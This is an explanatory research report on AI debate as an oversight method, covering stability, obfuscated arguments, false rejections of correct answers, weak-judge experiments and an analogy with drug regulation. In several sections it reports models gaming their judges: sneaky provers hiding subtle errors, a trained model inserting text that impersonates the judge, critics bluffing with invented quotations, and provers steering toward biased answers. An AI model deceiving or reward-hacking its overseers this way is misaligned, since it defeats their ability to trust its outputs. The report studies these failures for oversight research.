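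Soundness is the property that a dishonest debater with a false claim cannot reliably win, and a failure of soundness is a false approval. For every prover, there is an estimator who can hold the prover's average payoff to

(share of questions the prover answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

where η is a margin that the estimator can shrink by using more computation. A prover who gives true answers to 80 percent of questions therefore earns at most about 80 percent of what an honest prover could guarantee. During training, this should push the prover towards giving true answers.

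Soundness doesn't require stability. A fragile argument can stop the prover from establishing a true claim, but it doesn't help the prover establish a false one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore say that they need stability for usefulness, not safety.

Both properties hold on average. The theorem shows that lying brings no advantage over many questions, but the judge can still be wrong about a particular one. The estimator's strategy also depends on the prover's, so in training the estimator gets several rounds of practice against each new version of the prover.

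### How fragile is the argument?

A split of a main claim into subclaims is ρ-stable if errors of up to ε in the subclaims' probabilities can change the main claim's probability by at most ρ × ε. A stable argument has a low ρ.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a majority vote among published papers, two-thirds of which support a claim. Suppose the papers are 60 studies of a drug, 40 of them favourable, and the claim is that most of the studies favour the drug. At least 10 of the favourable studies would have to be wrong for the drug to lose its majority. An estimator who wants to deny the claim must therefore give each favourable study, on average, a 10/40 or 25 percent chance of being wrong. Doubting each study by 25 points changes the conclusion by 100 points, so ρ = 4.

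In a chain of 30 steps that must all hold, one wrong step breaks the chain. The estimator can therefore report that exactly one step is wrong, with a 1 in 30 chance for each. Doubts of only 3.3 points per step then produce the same 100-point change, so ρ = 30.

An honest prover wins by challenging one of the estimator's numbers. Challenging the estimate for a good study gains the prover 0.25 when the judge finds the study sound, but challenging a step in the chain gains only 0.033. The table shows how this affects the payoff an honest prover can guarantee, if every split has the same ρ and the stakes in the last round are 1.

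| Splits (d) | Majority of studies (ρ = 4) | Chain of 30 steps (ρ = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/16 | 1/900 |
| 2 | 1/64 | 1/27,000 |
| 3 | 1/256 | 1/810,000 |

A small guaranteed payoff is a problem because it must be distinguishable from the margin η that a dishonest prover might earn, so a smaller payoff requires a smaller η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a limit on the estimator's computation that grows as 1/η². After two splits, the chain therefore needs about (27,000/64)², or 180,000, times as much computation as the majority, even with the same number of subclaims in each split. The limit also grows eightfold with every subclaim added to a split. For 30 subclaims that factor alone is about 10^27, so a practical prover could split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

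A majority vote isn't always stable. Li and colleagues also consider a claim that 50 of 99 papers support. One bad paper among the 50 would overturn it, so ρ is 50, which is worse than the chain's.

### The corrected definition

The July 2026 revision corrected the definition of stability. The 2025 version limited changes in each subclaim's conditional probability, meaning its probability given the answers to earlier subclaims. The new version limits changes in its marginal probability, meaning its probability without assuming anything about the other subclaims. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the old definition caused an error in their main theorem, and that three researchers who joined the project for the revision found and fixed the error.

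In the 30-step chain, if the estimator's position is that exactly one step is wrong, each step's marginal probability is only 3.3 points too low. But under that position, the last step must be false if the first 29 hold, so its conditional probability is off by 100 points. The old definition counted this as a huge error, so an argument didn't have to withstand it. In the debate, however, an estimator can take this position with little penalty, because no single step's estimate looks badly wrong.

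### Why some true claims have to lose

Suppose the only argument for a true claim is a chain of 100 steps. The estimator can respond as it did to the dishonest prover, by giving the main claim a probability of zero and each step 99 percent. Every step is true, so the honest prover gains 0.01 in the last round, while the dishonest one averaged zero. If the stakes assume that ρ is at most 4, a prover with a stable argument could have guaranteed 1/16, or about 0.06, after one split. The honest prover's 0.01 is much closer to the result for a lie than to the result for a well-supported truth.

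Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that the rules have to reject arguments that cannot be checked, because the judge can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones. The difference in payoff shrinks as the chain gets longer. Allowing a higher ρ would let more true claims through, but to catch lies, the judge would need more debates and the estimator would need more computation.

But a true claim needs only one stable argument. If the prover can defend the claim with either a fragile chain of reasoning or several separate pieces of evidence, training will reward the prover for choosing the evidence. False rejections should therefore occur only when every argument the prover can find is fragile.

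Brown-Cohen and colleagues also argue that people should distrust fragile arguments anyway when each step depends on human judgment. If a judge is 99 percent reliable on each of 30 steps, and the errors are independent, the chance of judging them all correctly is only 74 percent. But a mathematical proof can have thousands of steps and still be certain. For mathematical subclaims, the researchers suggest requiring proofs that a computer can check, and using debate only for the rest.

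The difficulty with chains predates these rules. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) studied debates in which each side reveals facts one at a time, and called questions "unfair" when one side needs a more complex argument. For example, a debater can refute the claim that every statement on a list is true by showing that one is false, but the opponent may need as many rounds as there are statements to defend it.

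### Could better rules avoid these rejections?

Li and colleagues, who also worked on the revision, published a simpler set of rules in October 2026. The prover splits the claim into subclaims and says which are true. The opponent can win immediately by showing that the split's ρ is above a preset limit. Otherwise the opponent picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. In the drug example, the opponent picks one of the 40 studies that the prover calls favourable. If the main claim is false, at least 10 of those studies are not favourable, so the opponent has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of them, even if it knows nothing about the studies.

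In general, the chance of catching a lie is at least 1/ρ in each round, and at least 1/ρ^d in a debate of d rounds. Suppose a claim depends on 60 studies, each study on 60 other findings, and each finding on 60 measurements, with a two-thirds majority at every level. That makes 216,000 measurements, but a single debate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing a false claim, and 191 debates have at least a 95 percent chance. If everything at every level had to be true, the guaranteed chance per debate would be only 1 in 216,000, and reaching 95 percent would take about 647,000 debates. The original hope was that people could trust a huge argument after seeing a small part of it, which is still realistic for stable arguments but mostly not for chains.

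These rules protect against lies on every question, instead of on average. The same honest strategy also works against every opponent, which should make training easier. But the limit on fragile arguments remains, and Li and colleagues prove that no rules can do much better if the debaters can only put questions to the judge and see the answers. Checking a claim in this setting takes about ρ^d questions, however cleverly the debaters choose them. Splitting a chain of 216,000 steps differently doesn't help either. The prover could halve it repeatedly, so that each split has a ρ of only 2, but that takes 18 halvings, so checking the claim would still take about 2^18, or 262,000, questions.

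The proof leaves some room for better rules, which might use what the opponent knows about the subject or some known regularity in human judgment. Li and colleagues don't know how to do either.

### Doubts about the approach

Beth Barnes replied to Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that the technical work was impressive but shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Anyone can avoid false approvals by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes and Christiano had described the difficulty of doing this without also losing honest arguments that look the same, and Barnes didn't think the new rules solved their original examples.

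That criticism seems right. The new rules specify exactly which arguments lose and provably keep a prover from gaining by obfuscation, but they do so by accepting that some sound arguments will be rejected. Barnes also objected that the rules excluded every argument in which errors accumulate, such as a chain. This was true of the 2025 definition, which required the error in the main claim to be smaller than the largest error in a subclaim. The corrected definition allows chains but makes them resource-intensive. The correction matters for a chain of ten steps but hardly at all for a chain of a million.

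Barnes would prefer a rule that credits a fragile argument if the debaters could easily find any error in it. A mathematician who understands the primality test can quickly see whether a step in its proof is wrong, but nobody can do the same for a claim about the factors of RSA-2048. The rule would therefore credit the honest argument but not the dishonest one. However, the judge would need a way to learn which errors the debaters can find, and a dishonest prover has a strong incentive to exaggerate that ability.

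Other replies questioned the protection against false approvals. The commenter Gurkenglas asked what happens if the prover knows where the error is and the estimator doesn't. Geoffrey Irving answered that the theory assumes two debaters with similar knowledge and computing power, and that a much stronger prover could make arguments that the estimator couldn't defend against. Using two copies of the same model would help, especially if the estimator could see the prover's reasoning.

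Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to rate pleasant claims as probable. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so it could steer the debate toward claims on which the judge's answers contradict each other. The estimator would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving agreed that bias is a big issue. Debate is a shortcut for a much larger process of human judgment, and if that process would give the wrong answer, even a perfect shortcut would give the same wrong answer.

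Evidence that looks independent can also share a flaw, as when two drug trials use the same outdated comparison. The 2025 version relied on independent evidence to make arguments stable. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post, shows that if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of just 0.01, no amount of evidence is worth more than 100 independent pieces. The corrected definition allows for doubts that affect many studies at once. But the judge still has to decide whether 40 favourable studies of a drug are good evidence that it works or all repeat one mistake.

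Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debater can usually win in many ways, and can choose among them to influence what the judge believes about something else, even when the verdict is correct. They show this for doubly-efficient debate, where a debater can slightly bias many probability estimates without losing. Each estimate conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

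The number of false rejections depends on how often true claims have stable arguments, which none of these proofs can establish. Barnes thought it was easy to find true claims without stable arguments, and mentioned AI systems that learn to translate without any example translations. Such a system might translate a sentence correctly without having a compact argument for the translation that a person could follow. But Barnes allowed that these cases might be rare, and that the honest debaters in the 2020 experiments might have won more often by using several independent lines of evidence instead of one long chain.

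## How often do checkability rules reject correct AI answers?

None of the experiments described below measures how often a rule against uncheckable arguments rejects correct answers. To measure this directly, researchers would start with many answers they already know to be correct. AI debaters would look for the most robust argument they could find for each one, a judge would apply the rule, and the researchers would count how many answers lost. The closest experiments measure how often a weak judge rejects correct answers, or how much accuracy a model loses when it learns to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Nearly all of them use mathematics, programming or puzzles, because those have answer keys.

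### Thirty steps at 99 percent

The earliest evidence comes from the physics debates between people that Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. They published example arguments but no count of how often the honest side lost. The examples do suggest how a correct answer can lose. In one argument about icebergs, the honest debater had written more than 20 steps, but only one branch had reached a claim simple enough to judge. The debater expected to lose if the judge ruled on one particular step, because they hadn't thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations could support it.

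In the longer honest arguments of about 30 steps, the two sides barely disagreed about any single step. At their furthest apart, the honest debater gave a step about a 100 percent chance of being true and the dishonest debater gave it 96 percent. A judge who is 97 percent sure of a true step is therefore closer to the dishonest debater. The judge often needed to be 99 percent confident, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to expect.

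A judge who accepts each true step 99 percent of the time, and who has to accept every step, will reject the correct answer in a 30-step argument about one time in four. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of accepting all 30 true steps is 0.99^30, or 74 percent. The table gives the chance that a correct argument passes.

| Chance of accepting each true step | 10 steps | 30 steps | 100 steps |
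|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% | 90% |

In many debates the judge rules on only one step. If the opponent picks that step at random, the correct answer survives 99 percent of the time, but this falls to 74 percent if the opponent always knows which step the judge would get wrong. The real figure therefore depends on how well the opponent can predict the judge. Errors also tend to cluster, so more arguments are free of errors than the table implies. For example, a judge who misunderstands buoyancy will probably misjudge several steps about it in one debate and none in the next.

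The calculation covers only mistakes by the judge. In a prover-estimator debate, where the second AI system gives probabilities instead of looking for the error, a fragile 30-step argument can receive no credit even if the judge makes no mistakes.

### The legibility tax

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues trained large language models (LLMs) at OpenAI to write solutions that smaller models could check. They used grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model, the prover, tried to convince the verifier. It was rewarded for doing so with correct solutions in its "helpful" role and with wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then retrained the verifier on both sets of solutions and repeated the process.

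Over several rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People working under time limits also got better at judging the helpful solutions, although no people took part in the training game. They got worse at judging the sneaky solutions, because the errors in them had become subtler.

But the helpful prover solved fewer problems than a model trained only to get the right answer. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put accuracy at 60 percent for the checkable model and 80 percent for the other, so the checkable model gave a quarter fewer correct answers. The missing answers are more like a drug loss than false rejections, because the model never produced them for anyone to reject.

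Kim and Lee thought the tax arose because one model had to both get answers right and make its work checkable. They first trained a solver only to get answers right, then a translator to rewrite the solver's work in a form that a small verifier could check, while keeping the solver's answer. On 1,024 test problems, the solver was right 57.0 percent of the time and the translator 56.9 percent. When they instead trained a single model, in roughly the way Kirchner and colleagues had, it was right only 22.3 percent of the time.

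So this loss of accuracy may be avoidable, at least on easy problems. But the comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of splitting the job, because the single model had to write its checkable solution without working the problem out first. Kim and Lee acknowledge that this could have been another main cause of its low score. They also used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. A checker could still reject a translation that preserves the right answer.

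The choice of problems matters more. Every grade-school problem has a short solution that a child can follow, so a translator always has a simple solution to work toward. If the solver gets an answer only from patterns in its training data, there may be no such solution.

### Testing the prover-estimator rules

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, came closest to testing the rule itself. They trained copies of small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) to play both roles in a prover-estimator game on QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages several thousand words long. Larger commercial models judged the final subclaims.

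Neither player learned much. The estimator's accuracy in the main run stayed around 60 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing on evenly balanced claims. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. In a sample debate, the subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator rated nearly everything close to 50 percent.

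The negative rewards are not evidence of false rejections. A prover that defends true claims with stable arguments should earn a positive reward, but this prover did not produce coherent arguments, stable or otherwise, and the rule is supposed to give incoherent arguments no credit. Guan and Hou do not report how often correct answers lost, and they did not test hidden errors.

Guan and Hou argue that the failure reflects a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can teach, not just the size of the models. But they also list small models, limited computing power and shallow debates among the likely causes. Those causes seem enough to explain the failure, since a model that can't split a claim sensibly can't benefit from rules about how to split it. Guan and Hou also say that the results do not refute the theory.

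### Weak judges and capable critics

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, separated the two kinds of error. They paired strong AI debaters with weaker AI judges on 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, which require inferring a rule from examples of coloured grids. The proposer wrote an answer, and in debates a critic was then free to agree or disagree with it.

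They report errors as a share of all cases. Dividing by the number of correct or wrong answers gives the rates below.

| Debater / judge | Task | Correct answers rejected, answer only | Correct answers rejected, debate | Wrong answers approved, answer only | Wrong answers approved, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 35% | 1% | 40% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 17% | 0% | 36% | 22% |
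| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 6% | 5% | 65% | 33% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 5% | 5% | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Programming | 21% | 12% | 32% | 43% |

The Gemini figures are uncertain because other numbers in the paper imply 12 percent and 45 percent for the judge that saw only the answer.

The Opus judge best shows what happens when a judge relies only on what it can verify alone. It could solve only 29 percent of the puzzles itself. When shown correct answers without explanation, it tried to work out the rule, sometimes found a wrong one, and rejected 25 of the 72 answers. When the proposer could explain and defend the answer with no critic to oppose it, the judge rejected only 4 percent of correct answers but approved 70 percent of wrong ones. With a critic as well, it rejected 1 percent of correct answers and approved 47 percent of wrong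 ones.

In this case, most of the false rejections disappeared once the judge had help. The correct answers were checkable, but the judge couldn't check them alone. This is encouraging for debate in general, but it doesn't show how many correct answers would remain uncheckable whatever help the judge had. Elasky and colleagues note that the theory of obfuscated arguments doesn't directly apply to their debates, and they did not train the debaters to win.

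A poor critic can cause false rejections too. The critic in the weakest pair objected to about 16 percent of correct answers. A stronger critic, checking a correct program for a tournament problem, skipped a line that updates a counter and concluded that the program printed the wrong result. When the proposer pointed out the skipped line, the critic repeated the faulty calculation.

Judges often follow a mistaken critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), an expanded account of the experiments, compares verdicts on programming problems. The Qwen3.5-35B judge's recall, a measure of how many cases it identifies correctly, was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. This gap overstates the critic's influence, because critics are more likely to be wrong about hard problems, which the judge would also find hard. Elasky and colleagues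 still suspect that the judge often accepts what the critic says without checking it.

The expanded account adds results for mathematics, where the gpt-oss judge did better with a debate than when given only the proposer's defence, but no better than when given the answer alone. The one-sided defence had misled the judge, and adding the critic mostly corrected this.

### Who has to produce the error?

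Elasky and colleagues also changed the judge's instructions on the programming problems. The original instructions told the judge to work through an example, distrust the proposer's defence, require a specific failing input before ruling the program wrong, and lean toward "correct" when in doubt. The last two put the burden of proof on whoever says the program is wrong, the reverse of the prover-estimator rule.

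Removing all four instructions made almost no difference to the Qwen judge in debates, but improved its verdicts when only the proposer argued. The gpt-oss judge got worse in every format, partly because more of its verdicts were in a form the software couldn't read. Since the researchers removed the instructions together and never placed the burden on the proposer, the results can't show how many correct answers the prover-estimator rule would reject.

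They do show a problem with demanding a specific error. The demand protects correct answers only if somebody checks the error. In one debate, both the proposer and the critic correctly said that a program worked. The judge had been told to look for a counterexample, and it invented one. It rejected the program, claiming that the program would overwrite the last item of a list, although the line just above made that impossible.

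### Training with debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) trained models using the judge's verdicts as rewards, unlike in the experiments on weak judges. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and reward hacking means getting high scores without doing the task well. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. One copy of the model wrote a solution, another criticised it, and each received a higher reward when the judge took its side.

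| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45 percent of the gap between the judge alone and the answer key and, more usefully, accuracy held up as training continued. Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. By 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and accuracy was declining. Most of the benefit therefore seems to have come from fewer false approvals, although the researchers measured the judge with a single score that combines false approvals and false rejections.

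False rejections were the main danger when critiques had no length limit. In early experiments, the critic soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. The model could solve nearly two-thirds of the problems at the start, so unless its accuracy had already collapsed, the judge must have been rejecting most of its correct answers. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error, so it probably replaces some false rejections with false approvals.

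They also tried a judge that could not reason before answering and had to keep its verdict under fifty words. Critics beat it with invented quotations and confident bluffs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy to nearly what the normal judge achieved without a reply. Replies had made no difference in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, probably because those critics were free to agree and were not trained to win, so the proposer had fewer false accusations to answer.

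A critic trained with an answer key learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, but it learned only slowly to persuade the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the judge was hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from. If so, some correct answers will lose even when every debater identifies them as correct and argues for them.

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training with less computation. For each of 28 questions, the group generated 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the solutions that scored best with the judge. On programming problems, selection by the judge alone raised the approval rate but lowered accuracy. With a critic, the judge approved fewer solutions, and the selected ones were more often correct. Stricter judging therefore worked better here, but the results don't show how many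 correct solutions the judge rejected.

### Does a rejection during training matter?

Training can work even if the judge rejects most correct answers. Suppose it approves 40 percent of correct answers and 10 percent of wrong ones. A correct answer then earns four times as much reward on average as a wrong one, so the model learns to prefer correct answers. Kenton and colleagues describe a similar experiment on easier problems in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms.

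In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that after training they would keep only the model's first answer and discard the debate. No judge could then reject a correct answer before it reached the user. They call the method conservative because a solution has to be overwhelmingly convincing to win.

A given rejection rate does more harm if the rejections are concentrated in one type of question. Suppose the judge approves 70 percent of correct answers overall but hardly ever approves one that depends on a long calculation. On those questions, the model would get more reward for a simple wrong answer that sounds plausible, and it would learn to give one. The 70 percent average would not show this. The legibility tax could arise in the same way, if the model stops giving correct answers that it can't make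 convincing.

### When a computer can check the argument

A mathematician or an AI system can avoid the 30-step problem by writing a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Mathematicians have used Lean to verify major proofs.

If a checker made one mistake in a billion steps, a correct proof of a million steps would still pass 99.9 percent of the time. The argument's length and fragility then hardly matter, since nobody has to guess where an error might be. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means, but the statement is usually much shorter than the proof. A rule that refused credit to uncheckable arguments would reject few true theorems if AI systems could write formal proofs of most of them. It would still reject those that a system has good evidence for but can't prove.

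Debate may even be counterproductive here. Some of Arcadia Alignment's questions asked for proofs in Lean, but an AI model judged them instead of the proof checker. On those questions, letting the proposer reply to the critic lowered accuracy, and extra time to think helped more than a debate.

A correct answer in mathematics can also come with a bad argument. In one of Elasky and colleagues' trial debates, the proposer gave the right number for a problem about sequences but never properly justified the step the solution depended on. A strict rule would reject this answer, which is a false rejection if the user wants the number but a correct one if the user wants a proof.

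Programs are harder to check than proofs because the tests may be wrong. Elasky and colleagues reviewed 1,140 tasks in BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, and flagged quality problems in 57 percent of them. One task asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. January 1 to January 10 is ten dates, but the test required nine. In 243 cases the tests were weak enough to pass trivial programs. If a judge correctly rejected such a program, the results would count that as a false rejection. Some measured errors are therefore errors in the tests.

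### Forecasts and research judgment

The experiments provide no false rejection rate for forecasts, research judgment or other claims that rest mainly on experience, but there are reasons to expect a higher rate than in mathematics. Barnes and Christiano thought that experts can justifiably be 90 percent confident in many more answers than they could support with an argument that a layperson can check step by step. An expert may trust a concept because it has worked in hundreds of earlier cases, and those cases may not reduce to a list of simple premises. In an example from the discussion below their post, someone who has solved many physics problems feels that one approach will get messy while another will stay clean. That feeling may be reliable, but the judge in a debate would have little to examine.

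False rejections are also hard to count when the answers are forecasts. Suppose an AI system gives each of 100 events a 70 percent chance, and 70 of them happen. The forecasts were good, but no single outcome shows whether its forecast was right or wrong, so researchers would have to compare rejected and accepted forecasts over many questions. A judge can check the system's record on similar questions, so a rule that accepted a good record as evidence might reject far fewer good forecasts than one that accepted only step-by-step arguments. Records are much less useful for events that are decades away or unlike any before.

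Questions of research judgment, such as which experiment to run next, often have no agreed answer. Elasky and colleagues don't know whether their results will carry over to such questions, where arguments may not divide neatly into parts. Kenton and colleagues expect a judge to have more trouble telling a sound argument from a merely persuasive one when no objective answer exists. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of the answer key. Researchers could then measure how often the weaker judge rejects what the stronger one accepts. But if both judges tend to reject unfamiliar ideas, they could both reject a good one, and the researchers would count that rejection as correct.

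## What does the drug record show about a proof rule for AI debate?

A critic of strict debate rules might draw on the history of drug approval to argue as follows:

1. Strict proof requirements kept many good drugs from patients.
2. A debate rule that gives no credit to uncheckable arguments is strict in the same way.
3. So the debate rule would reject many true claims.

Neither the drug studies nor the debate papers test this argument, and the comparisons below are this report's own unless attributed to a named researcher. The first premise holds up fairly well, the second only in part, and the conclusion is too strong. The drug record gives good reason to expect that the rule would reject some true claims and that developers would have trouble noticing, but no basis for estimating how many true claims it would reject.

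### Why no percentage carries over

The drug studies measured the drop in launches, the delays and the lost welfare, but none measured the share of good drugs that the rules stopped. The closest figure is Peltzman's finding that the number of new compounds fell by about 60 percent, which is not a rejection rate.

Suppose launches fell from 40 a year to 16. If 4 of the original 40 were useless, patients lost between 20 and 24 of 36 good drugs, or 56 to 67 percent. If 12 were useless, a share close to the failure rate in the FDA's review of older products, patients lost between 12 and 24 of 28 good drugs, or 43 to 86 percent. And if the law caused only half of that fall, it may have stopped between 0 and 12 of the 28 good drugs.

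Even an exact rate would describe only the drugs that companies had in their laboratories around 1962. AI systems will make claims about mathematics, software and the future, and the share of claims with checkable arguments probably varies widely by subject.

### Delay and loss

The first premise covers both drug lag and drug loss. The evidence for lag is good, since Wardell could list the drugs that British patients had and Americans lacked. But lag has hardly any counterpart in debate, because AI systems can argue and get a verdict quickly. A true claim that nobody can defend is more like a drug loss, for which the evidence is much weaker.

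By the end of the twentieth century, most new drugs reached Americans first, although the law still required substantial evidence. Much of the lag's harm had therefore come from how officials applied the standard. A debate rule could also do more harm than its designers intended, for example if the judge misreads long arguments or a length limit cuts them off.

### Testing a drug and testing an argument

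The second premise is right that both rules require a particular kind of evidence. The FDA doesn't count testimonials, and a long chain of plausible steps gets little or no credit in a prover-estimator debate, even if every step is true.

But a trial tests the drug itself. What happens to patients who take Tarvolin, the invented heart drug, depends largely on the drug, while the judge in a debate usually sees only arguments about the claim. When a good drug fails a well-designed trial, the cause is usually bad luck, which the company can make less likely by enrolling more patients. A true claim with only a fragile argument has a more lasting problem, because repeating the debate doesn't make the argument less fragile.

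More computation can help, but under the limit that Li and colleagues proved, checking a very fragile argument can take more computation than any realistic budget allows. Drug companies sometimes face a similar limit, as when a disease has too few patients for a large trial, but most can get better evidence if they are willing to pay for it.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo, in a reply to Barnes and Christiano, suggested letting debaters make predictions and test them, which would make debates more like drug trials. The debaters in Barnes and Christiano's experiments could not do this. Ngo pointed out that people argued for thousands of years and learned little outside mathematics, then advanced quickly once they also relied on empirical predictions. A debater who could run an experiment might replace a fragile argument with an observation. That would help with claims about software or chemistry,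 but not with claims about events decades away.

Ngo also doubted that the physics questions in those experiments were typical. They were meant to be counterintuitive and sometimes confused people with doctorates in physics. Experts might learn to refute the misleading arguments after a few weeks of practice. If so, a judge could safely give credit to more long arguments in subjects that the debaters know well.

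### Losses that nobody sees

A claim rejected in an AI debate leaves a transcript, so an AI developer could thoroughly investigate a random sample of rejected claims. This would be expensive, and impossible for some claims. Nobody could do anything similar for the drugs missing from Peltzman's count, because a drug that nobody developed leaves no file at the FDA.

Developers would also have a rough warning signal in the prover's payoff. In a prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with stable arguments can guarantee a known average payoff. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers can therefore compare the prover's actual payoff with this average to tell whether training has succeeded. But they can't tell from a low payoff whether the prover is lying or knows true things that it can't defend.

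The FDA's incentives may carry over less well. Seidman observed that a critic could make almost any approval look unwise by showing that the evidence fell short of the highest standards and that the drug would injure someone, while ignoring the benefits. One official said the responsibility was too heavy for an agency to bear alone, and that the FDA sought outside advice partly to share it. An AI developer could face similar criticism after approving a harmful answer, though.

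However, the developer also sells the model. If its rule rejects too many good answers, the model becomes less useful and customers may leave, whereas the FDA lost no sales when it refused a drug. Commercial pressure could therefore make developers too lenient, just as Ralph Nader feared drug companies would make the FDA too lenient.

### What a model learns not to claim

Companies dropped drugs when proof would have cost more than the drugs could earn. Training a model under a strict proof rule could discourage claims more strongly, because training changes the model itself. A company that shelves Tarvolin still has the compound and can return to it if the rules change, whereas a model trained under a strict rule may stop making certain claims altogether.

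Suppose a model predicts that a new alloy will probably crack in the cold, because it resembles hundreds of alloys that did, but can't give a short argument for this. It could instead report that four of six published tests found no cracks, which is easy to check but less useful. If the second statement reliably gets more reward, the model will learn to make statements like it. Counting rejected claims would then miss the loss, because the model would no longer make claims like the first.

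The same pressure can help by pushing a prover toward stable arguments, much as the 1962 law pushed drug companies from testimonials toward controlled trials. But the prover must try stable arguments during training before it can learn that they win. Elasky and colleagues list exploration among the assumptions behind the safety case for debate.

A company that can't prove its drug works may not apply for approval, but a prover has to answer the question. If neither answer has a stable argument, the prover can still get the small reward at the start of the debate, and it is more likely to get it if the estimator already rates its answer as probable. The prover may therefore learn to give the answer the estimator rates as probable, even when that answer is wrong and a less probable one is true.

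### Debaters that learn to exploit the judge

Tarvolin can't adapt to the FDA's standards, though its manufacturer can learn what impresses the agency and may choose a weak comparison treatment or a convenient outcome. But the manufacturer runs only a few trials, while training repeatedly rewards a debater for whatever sways the judge, including tricks that nobody anticipated.

A commenter on Ngo's reply warned that a hard enough search for high ratings will find the places where the ratings are wrong. Ngo agreed, but hoped that debate would first increase the complexity of the arguments people can reliably evaluate. For example, suppose a judge's score is the sum of an argument's real merit and an independent error, both normally distributed, and the error has ten times the variance of the merit. If an argument scores 11 points above average, then on average 1 of those points comes from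 merit and 10 come from error.

If the judge accepted arguments it could not check, training would favour the most persuasive ones, and many of those could be false. This is a reason to be stricter with AI debaters than the drug record alone would suggest.

### Trying again

Repeating a failed pivotal trial is expensive for a drug company, whereas a debater can easily argue a rejected claim again. This helps true claims that lost by accident, but it also gives false claims more chances to be accepted.

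*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) studies a person who questions an AI system about a single claim. Each check the claim passes adds evidence, and the person accepts the claim once there is enough. If the claim fails a check or the rounds run out first, the person rejects it. Every extra check protects against false claims but gives a true claim another chance to fail.

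We can quantify this with their formulas. Suppose each check has at least a 1 in 4 chance of exposing a false claim, the AI responds adequately 99 percent of the time, and the person does 98 percent of checks correctly.

| Highest chance of accepting a false claim | Checks needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 11 | 72% |
| 0.1% | 25 | 47% |

With the 5 percent limit, a true claim that gets two independent attempts has at least a 92 percent chance of passing at least one. But a false claim that gets twenty attempts could have a 64 percent chance. In the system that Zhang and colleagues describe, revising a claim starts a new review, so the limit applies to each version separately. A judge who allows twenty attempts could set the limit for each at 0.25 percent, which keeps a false claim's total chance of passing at or below 5 percent, or could require new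 evidence before hearing a claim again.

Repetition helps with accidents, such as a misread record, but not with a claim whose only argument is fragile, unless the debater finds a better one.

### "Not shown" as a third verdict

When the FDA refuses Tarvolin for lack of evidence, it hasn't found that Tarvolin is useless. Patients can't buy the drug either way, so the distinction doesn't help them. But if an AI system answers "not shown" rather than "false", the person who asked can act on the difference, perhaps by looking for more evidence.

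Some recent debate designs allow a verdict of "unresolved". In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), an AI adjudicator can rule that a criticism is valid, that the reply is valid, or that the dispute is unresolved. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also uses such a verdict in comparing models on mathematics that people may be unable to grade in full. A critic can win by finding an error, or by showing that an answer leaves out so much that nobody could check it with reasonable effort. If the human adjudicators can't resolve the criticism, the researchers drop the case from the ranking, so it counts for neither side.

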